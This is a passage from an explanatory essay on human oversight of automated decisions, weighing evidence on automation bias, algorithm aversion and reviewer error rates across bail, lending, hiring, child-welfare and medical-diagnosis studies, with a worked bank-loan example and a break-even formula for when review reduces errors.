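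Green assigns more of the responsibility to the vendors and the police leadership, who introduced a poorly tested technology, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The lawyer for Williams, who is Black, took a similar view and told the local news site BridgeDetroit that the "original sin" was using the technology at all. CBS News' *Wrongful arrest exposes racial bias in facial recognition technology* quotes Craig as saying that the system would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself, which was against department policy. Green presents this as an admission that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but it is not a measured error rate. It does mean that Craig was counting on investigators to throw out nearly every false match.

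It was fair to blame the detectives, who had a written warning, several months and the power to look for other evidence, so they are not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. But blaming them was not enough, because disciplining a detective does nothing about the next false match. The city settled with Williams for $300,000 in 2024, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, an announcement by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, sets out the new rules. Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly follows one, and they need independent evidence before they hold such a line-up. These rules address how the error spread from one check to the next, which a reminder to be more careful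 would not have done.

### Whether responsibility makes reviewers careful

Defenders of review can reply that blame is useful, since an analyst who must answer for a wrongful refusal is more likely to read the accounts. Some evidence supports them. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the decisions and good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly. But experts also know more than casual workers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motive from that of knowledge.

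The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. Reviewers who are held responsible might overcome that reluctance, but they would have to do so for every file, including those they check at the end of the day.

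It is less useful when reviewers become less vigilant without noticing. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on systems that give people direct answers. People relied on these systems more over time, and when the advice later turned out to be wrong, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. He also argues that deferring to a system can be rational in a workplace with tight deadlines and productivity targets, where questioning an output takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

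The pilots of Flight 447 had a strong reason to be careful because their own lives were at stake. Elish reports that two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor, and that none of them understood what the plane was doing. Caring more would not help the bank's analyst notice a misread income figure either.

Fear of blame may even push her to agree with the system whenever it recommends refusal. If she overrides a red score and the baker defaults, the file will show that she ignored a warning, but if she confirms a wrongful refusal, her mistake will probably stay hidden.

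### Why critics still call oversight necessary

The numbered argument shows only that review is insufficient. People who hold this view need other reasons to show that oversight is also necessary. One reason is that designers cannot foresee every case. Whoever built the bank's score, for example, probably did not think of roadworks outside a bakery. Elish observes that nobody can program an automated system for every event, and that most accidents involve a combination of circumstances its designers did not anticipate. Green makes a similar point about government algorithms, which apply rules fixed in advance and cannot adapt to new or marginal circumstances.

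Critics also believe that institutions owe reasons to the people they make decisions about. Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics or context. He cites research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and trustworthy than humans' decisions, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. The baker may want to argue with someone who can understand his argument and change the result.

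Finally, somebody must be able to stop a system that is doing harm. Kasneci and Kasneci judge oversight by whether an institution can still actually slow, challenge and, if necessary, stop the system. Green criticizes human oversight but does not want algorithms to run without it. He would require agencies to justify a system publicly before they use it, and to show evidence that any oversight they propose will work.

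Someone who supervises aggregate results can stop the system without reviewing every case, if the bank authorizes that person to suspend the score. The duty to give reasons requires more individual attention, but mainly for applicants whom the bank turns down. The bank could let the system approve loans by itself and have an analyst decide every refusal, although borrowers may also suffer if the system approves loans they cannot repay.

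The best argument for reviewing everything is that a system may not recognise, and so may not flag, an unforeseen problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who step in only on exceptions need a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. Yet reading every file helps only if the relevant fact is in the file or the reviewer already knows it. The baker's accounts show a fall in takings but not the roadworks that caused it. He knows about the roadworks, and letting him contest the refusal might bring them to light with less work than reviewing every application.

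Green warns that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. Delay also matters more in some cases than others. The baker may be able to wait a few weeks for a corrected decision, but no appeal could give Williams back his 30 hours in custody. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes. People would approve individual decisions only when they exceed a certain value or affect a vulnerable group. For the rest, they would watch for exceptions and study aggregate results. If an applicant would struggle to complain, someone would then look at his case before the bank acted.

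## The view that case-by-case review should be replaced

Some critics think routine approval achieves little and would stop asking a person to approve every output, but they disagree about what to do instead. Advocates of *aggregate control* would let an accurate system decide, while people set its goals, test it, monitor its results and stop it if it goes wrong. Advocates of *refusal* hold that a system that needs constant correction should not be used, even if people review its outputs. In the bank example, aggregate control would let the score decide the baker's case without the analyst, while refusal would mean the bank stopped using the score.

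### Letting the system decide

Palmer argues in *The red flag for AI?* that compulsory approval of every AI decision would slow the technology as Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 slowed self-propelled vehicles. The Act required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of each one. Palmer accepts that an AI system can repeat one error at scale, but thinks organisations can control that risk better by testing the system before use, monitoring it and installing "circuit breakers" that halt it. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, objects that under current rules AI is measured closely and people are simply trusted. Hardoon, a former chief data officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, would judge both by the same standards, including bias audits and fatigue monitoring for people.

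The argument depends on systems being more accurate than their reviewers, and in some medical evaluations they are, by a wide margin. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. It starts with a patient's initial complaint and has to ask for further facts and order tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, who could consult reference works. On 325 emergency cases the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

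Most of the advantage came from the underlying models. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone from a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the hard cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in an earlier study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Some of the experiments used real emergency cases.

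Microsoft's cases were written simulations. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the simulation could generate answers missing from a patient's file, and that the researchers did not measure what happened to patients. Specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases, took no part. The physicians also worked without the AI, so the study shows a gap in accuracy but not what would happen if they reviewed the system's diagnoses.

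### What overrides do to accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the bank's analyst does. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

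On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Adding people made results worse when the AI alone outperformed them (g = −0.54), but when the people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46).

One group of experiments in the analysis produced both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

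Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

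The follow-up gives less support to the encouraging half of the 2024 findings. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were stronger. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons between studies do not establish causes. They checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work.

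In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied real bail decisions in a large American city, where judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. A tool scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

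Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool as follows:

1. Take the share of defendants the judge releases, for example 80 out of 100.
2. Find the proportion of those 80 who miss court or are arrested again. Call this M(judge).
3. Estimate the same proportion for the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. Call this M(tool).
4. Subtract: Δ = M(judge) − M(tool). If Δ is above zero, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

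Because the judge and the tool release the same number of people, the method does not penalise a judge for being more lenient. Step 3 is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers therefore used outcomes under the lenient judges to estimate how the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. The result depends heavily on that estimate. With only best-case and worst-case assumptions about jailed defendants, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have been worse than the tool. However, several ways of making the estimate gave similar answers.

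On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. The weaker judges were also easily swayed by other cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

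The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on factors such as mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found another problem with discretion in a separate study of bail recommendations. Judges followed lenient recommendations unevenly, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

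These judges had training, authority and information the tool lacked, and most of them still made its decisions worse. That is hard to reconcile with the view that oversight is enough as long as a competent person is free to disagree. But a city that abolished overrides would also lose the improvements its best judges make. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every judge, because a policy's effect depends on the judge's skill. A court could allow overrides only by judges whose records justify it, which is close to what Hardoon proposes, but it would need this kind of measurement to identify those judges.

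The bank also doesn't learn which of the applicants it refuses would have repaid. People who supervise its aggregate results would notice a rise in defaults and could halt the system, but they would miss a rise in wrongful refusals unless the bank looked for them, for example by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse because of their scores.

### Refusing to use the system

Advocates of refusal have worse systems in mind. Green argues that agencies should repair or abandon a system that needs many corrections. In his account, officials may want overrides because they doubt the system's accuracy or because it ignores something the decision requires. Either way, the agency is relying on reviewers to make up for a fault in the system. By this argument, adding a reviewer to every case could not make Michigan's fraud system acceptable.

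Green would ban some uses of AI no matter how accurate the system is. He supports "red lines" against police facial recognition and predictive policing (software that forecasts crime) because critics argue that these uses violate basic rights and that better software or better reviewers would not fix the problem. By the time he wrote, several American jurisdictions had banned or suspended such tools. He believes only a ban on police facial recognition would prevent harms like the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Detroit instead kept the technology and restricted how its officers use it.

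For other uses, Green asks how far the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

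Green largely agrees with advocates of aggregate control when a trustworthy algorithm makes a decision that needs little discretion. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

Rejecting an automated system does harm if the people who decide in its place do worse. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for identifying defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents and went back to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust the city's choices, but the change left more defective pipes in the ground for longer.

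A blanket ban on systems that need constant correction would also have excluded the AI that classified birds, which was wrong 27% of the time but still helped people do better. Such a tool could be allowed under Green's table because an experiment showed a benefit. The 2026 meta-analysis suggests that such benefits may be harder to obtain with generative AI, which is a reason to test each use before relying on review to make up for a weak system.

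### What a measured target leaves out

Aggregate control has a different weakness because it measures success against a target that somebody chose. In bail decisions, the law sets the target, since judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing and college admissions have several legitimate aims, which makes it hard to say whether an override was a mistake. For example, a judge may predict the risk accurately and still depart from a risk score at sentencing because the crime was minor.

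Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be put into numbers, which changes the nature of the decision. Having a person make the final choice may not prevent this. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw risk scores gave risk more weight relative to other considerations.

Advocates of aggregate control can reply that people would still set the goals, and would do so once and openly instead of leaving them to each analyst's private opinion. For instance, the bank's directors could decide to accept more defaults to keep small shops open. This works when the directors can state the trade-off in advance, but less well when the right balance depends on facts that emerge only in the individual case.

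The records used to judge a system may also contain errors. Libnanews reports that clinicians rechecked 71 cases from the emergency dataset used in Microsoft's study and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. A system that matched the original records perfectly would have been wrong about those 13 patients.

Exceptional cases are a further problem, because one mistake barely changes an average. Huq recounts how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the error until one conscientious person looked into the result. A circuit breaker would not have helped her, because it halts a system only when it is failing many people. The baker also needs a way to get his refusal corrected.

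### The claim to a human decision

The baker might feel that he is owed a decision by a person, however accurate the machine is. Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision from the state: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that people have an interest in taking part and offering reasons, that machines do not give individual or reasoned consideration, and that their use causes wider social harms, such as shifts in power. He concludes that none of these supports a general right. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would have to predict well and respect due process, privacy and equality.

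Huq would not extend the proposal to ethical or morally charged judgments, or to decisions where a machine has nothing suitable to predict. For instance, an employer should not let a machine evaluate staff if no good measure of job performance exists.

Huq is also wary of giving everyone an appeal to a human. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. If fallible reviewers raise those grades, the appeals add errors and favour people who know how to complain. He would therefore have reviewers examine the tool's overall performance as well as single cases. Under his approach, the baker would be entitled to a sound score and a way to challenge it, but not to the analyst's judgment in every application.

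Other writers argue that people are owed more than a correct result. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that a machine's decision about someone's life or liberty can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it is right, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the philosopher John Tasioulas similarly doubts whether AI, even if it produced better outcomes, could justify its decisions, answer for them, or show the reciprocity and solidarity that are possible when one human judges another.

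Neither alternative to routine review dismisses this claim entirely. For a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, Palmer would keep a human who can hear that person and change the outcome. Refusing to use AI for a decision leaves it with people by default, though it doesn't make them better at it. Green wants human judgment where ethics or context matter but doubts that everyone should have a general right to it.

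The claim that a person should be responsible for each decision is hardest to satisfy in bail cases, where liberty is at stake and most judges make worse predictions than the tool. A court could order its judges to follow the tool's score, but then they would not be meaningfully responsible for the decision. If judges can overrule the score, the court has to accept that some of them will detain or release the wrong people.

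The baker has a weaker claim when he applies for a business loan, since his life and liberty are not at stake. The bank could offer him a choice between a quick decision based on the score and a slower one by an analyst. Huq reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a broad opt-out of this kind for individuals. The choice would matter only if the analyst then examined his accounts and made up her own mind.

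## Do reviewers catch wrong outputs?

An analyst who examines the baker's accounts and makes up her own mind may improve the bank's decisions or make them worse, depending on the share of wrong outputs she corrects (*h*) and the share of right outputs she overrides (*f*). If she approves everything, both are zero and the bank makes the same number of mistakes as it would without her.

### When review reduces errors

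Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Review changes the error rate as follows:

1. Before review, the error rate is e.
2. The reviewer corrects a share h of the wrong outputs, which removes e × h.
3. She overrides a share f of the right outputs, which adds (1 − e) × f.
4. After review, the error rate is e − e × h + (1 − e) × f.

Review therefore reduces errors only if e × h, the share of all outputs that are wrong and caught, is greater than (1 − e) × f, the share that are right but wrongly overridden. For example, suppose a reviewer catches 30% of wrong outputs, wrongly overrides 1% of right ones, and reviews 10,000 cases from each of two systems.

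| | System wrong in 2% of cases | System wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs she corrects | 60 | 300 |
| Right outputs she spoils | 98 | 90 |
| Errors after review | 238 | 790 |

She increases the good system's errors by 19% and reduces the poor system's by 21%, although she is equally skilled in both jobs. She overrides only one right output in a hundred, but a system that is right 98% of the time produces 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so she has far more chances to spoil a decision than to repair one. At that rate, she would have to catch more than 49% of the good system's mistakes to reduce its errors. Solving the inequality for e gives her break-even point, f ÷ (h + f), which is 0.01 ÷ 0.31, or about 3.2%. If the system's error rate is below that, the bank would make fewer mistakes without her.

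The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. If her 60 corrections caught missed cancers and the 98 outputs she spoiled led only to needless follow-up scans, a hospital would still want her to review. The formula also compares review with letting the system decide alone, not with people deciding without AI.

Few studies report both how often reviewers reject wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. If every disagreement became an override, the overrides would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. The experts also often recognised a bad assessment without changing their own rating, so reviewers may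 notice more errors than they correct.

Neither rate is a fixed trait of the reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes tests of an AI reviewer that checked AI-written drafts for a single wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose. It caught 32% of the wrong figures when it could look up one line and all of them when it could look up nine. Tests of one AI model are not evidence about people. But if people also check less when they expect fewer errors, h will fall as the system improves.

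### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias lowers h and takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice despite information that contradicts it, as the analyst would if she refused the baker over a red score when his accounts were sound. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research, where pilots in highly automated cockpits tended to rely on the system's cues instead of looking for information themselves.

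The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are. This raises f. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks such as diagnosis, where somebody could in principle know the right answer. Researchers have mostly discussed aversion in forecasts of what people will do, such as whether a student will succeed or a defendant will return to court. A lending decision is a forecast, so the bank has reason to worry about both.

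### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what physicians do when a good system breaks down. They asked 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 with more experience) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. All had read that the system was 96% accurate in validation.

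The researchers had edited the system's recommendations so that they got worse with each block of ten. Nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third, and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

In the first block, participants classified 81.5% of the sounds correctly. They would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation, so their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected. They must have rejected more than 9% of the correct recommendations, even if they caught none of the wrong ones.

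Participants' accuracy had fallen to 58.3% by the last block. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so their accuracy directly measures h, the share of errors they caught. They would have caught about half by flipping a coin.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The accuracy of these first, unaided answers did not decline over the experiment. From the second block onwards, participants with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than those first answers. Some of them were abandoning correct judgments because of the bad advice. Judging first did not protect participants. In the last block, those who did so got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first.

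After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported a decline when the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Among participants who judged first, confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

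Doctors in a clinic might catch more or fewer errors than these participants did. A doctor with a patient in the room can measure blood pressure or ask about breathlessness, while the participants had only a recording and a few facts such as the patient's age group and sex. But real faults may be subtler than a fall to zero, and doctors also work under fatigue and time pressure. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results. It is also unclear how much of the last block's result came from the mismatched pictures.

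### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They told the radiologists that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

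A radiologist who gives a wrong rating after a right suggestion must have departed from that suggestion, so we can calculate both h and f from the published figures. The last column shows the result of applying the break-even formula to h and f.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong (h) | System error rate above which their review would reduce errors |
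|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

Even the very experienced readers would have improved a system's results only if it was wrong more than a quarter of the time. That estimate is rough, since the right and wrong suggestions concerned different mammograms and some overrides could have been disagreements about neighbouring categories. Sánchez points out that the AI was fake, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in a hospital.

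In a newer eye-tracking study described by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 39% with the prompts and 71% without them. Such errors of omission may be harder to guard against than bad suggestions because nothing on the screen marks the area for a second look. The study was small, and its researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

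False alarms mislead people too, though experience can protect against them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and did not fall for very experienced readers.

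An AI system that is usually right can help people on the whole even though its mistakes mislead them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Sánchez reports the results of the largest test, a Swedish breast-screening trial with almost 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

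That trial compared AI-supported reading with ordinary reading, so it does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. Another trial in Sánchez's review also measured the AI alone. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial does not directly measure f, because the physicians could consult the model as they liked and were not reviewing finished diagnoses, but the results suggest that people leave much correct advice unused.

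Checking an AI agent is also difficult because the reviewer has to follow a long series of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants using the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries, missed small errors that greatly affected the result.

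### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the bank's situation is the one by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that the EDPS cites. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The applicants they judged were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and decided how much of a loan to return in a game.

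The researchers used the applicants' results to train two kinds of model. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. They earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. The researchers told those who got advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

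Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in about 55% of cases, whichever model it came from. Because they were choosing between two applicants, someone who ignored the advice would still have agreed with it about half the time. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation.

The reviewers overrode many recommendations, but they did not override the biased model more often than the fair one. If an analyst's overrides have nothing to do with whether the output is right, h equals f and the formula reduces to e greater than 50%, so she would help only if the system were wrong more often than right. Gaudeul and colleagues did not sort individual recommendations into right and wrong, and their figures don't give h and f directly. Still, a warning about discrimination should have led reviewers to override the biased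 model more often, and it didn't.

Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

The professionals' own biases also affected their choices. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences had about as much effect with either model as with no AI, so the fair model did not cancel them. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate at which they followed the advice, but their aversion did not protect the women whom the generic model marked down. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025),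 the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The professionals could contribute little in this experiment because they saw six facts about each applicant, and the generic model had used all six. In follow-up interviews, participants said their value lay in assessing a person's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them do. They also said that at work they seldom learn whether a decision turned out well, and that they needed more guidance on when to override.

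### People who resisted bad advice

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. Call workers decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. It marks the most serious cases as mandatory investigations, which a worker can drop only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

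The workers caught many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that they chose well, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, workers were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low.

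Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. The difference is meaningful, especially since workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop such a case, but they still investigated more than half of the mistakenly marked cases. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that workers noticed overestimates.

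The staff do not appear to have ignored the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases in which the correct score would have required an investigation, up from 58% of comparable cases before. In this study, an "error" is a departure from the score the tool should have shown, but that correct score could also be wrong about a child. The visits only partly remove this limitation.

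Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from an expert. The researchers found no automation bias in this experiment, in a second one that repeated the test, or in a further repeat with Dutch civil servants.

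The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and predictions from an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It did not appear among the civil servants, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials alert to discrimination by algorithms. Where it occurs, h depends on the applicant. The same analyst could catch a wrongful refusal for one baker and miss one for another because the refusal matched what she already believed about people like him.

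Reviewers who defer equally to machines and human experts may still miss errors. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. If a bank wants to know whether its analysts catch bad scores, it matters little whether they would have believed a colleague just as readily.

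Some reviewers catch a machine's errors more often than a person's. In breast screening, two readers often examine the same images in turn. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a human. After a wrong first reading, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if that reading came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because at the chosen threshold the AI raised more false alarms than human first readers.

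### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is whether reviewers had information of their own. Allegheny's call workers heard the call and could search the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool had read a zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the result. The tool also displayed no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might equally have persuaded workers to stop looking at the records. The hiring and lending professionals had no information that the generic model lacked. Schlicker's participants could replay the sound, but a faint murmur is hard to be sure of, and a confident recommendation can sway an unsure listener. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. The bank's analyst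 is in the call workers' position if she can compare a misread income figure with the baker's real accounts, and in the professionals' position if she has only the model's inputs.

Prior expertise helps, but less reliably. The call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions on mammograms and removed it in the aneurysm study, at least for false alarms. It made no measurable difference in the heart-sound experiment. Expertise probably has to be in the task itself to help. A cardiologist's years in practice may help little if she seldom classifies recordings from a laptop, and only one in six of Schlicker's participants had used digital auscultation before.

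Error rates also differ widely between studies. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and half of all the recommendations in the heart-sound experiment were wrong. In Allegheny, most displayed scores were correct or nearly so. Frequent errors should make people suspicious, so laboratory results would overstate how much reviewers catch when errors are rare. Suspicious reviewers also reject more right outputs, which these results may also overstate. An h measured at one error rate is therefore a poor guide to performance at another, and the formula needs both rates measured under the same working conditions.

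Most of the discouraging results come from laboratory studies, while the Allegheny result comes from real work. A hotline worker who ignores a sign of abuse may leave a child in danger, and a test set can't reproduce that pressure. But there are few field studies, and not all of them show reviewers doing well. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues, who were also doing real work, did worse than the tool.

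A bank can't work out both rates from its own files alone, because they don't show which refused applicants would have repaid. It would see the damage its analysts do by overriding red scores, but very little of the damage they fail to prevent.

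## How much of an output must a reviewer understand?

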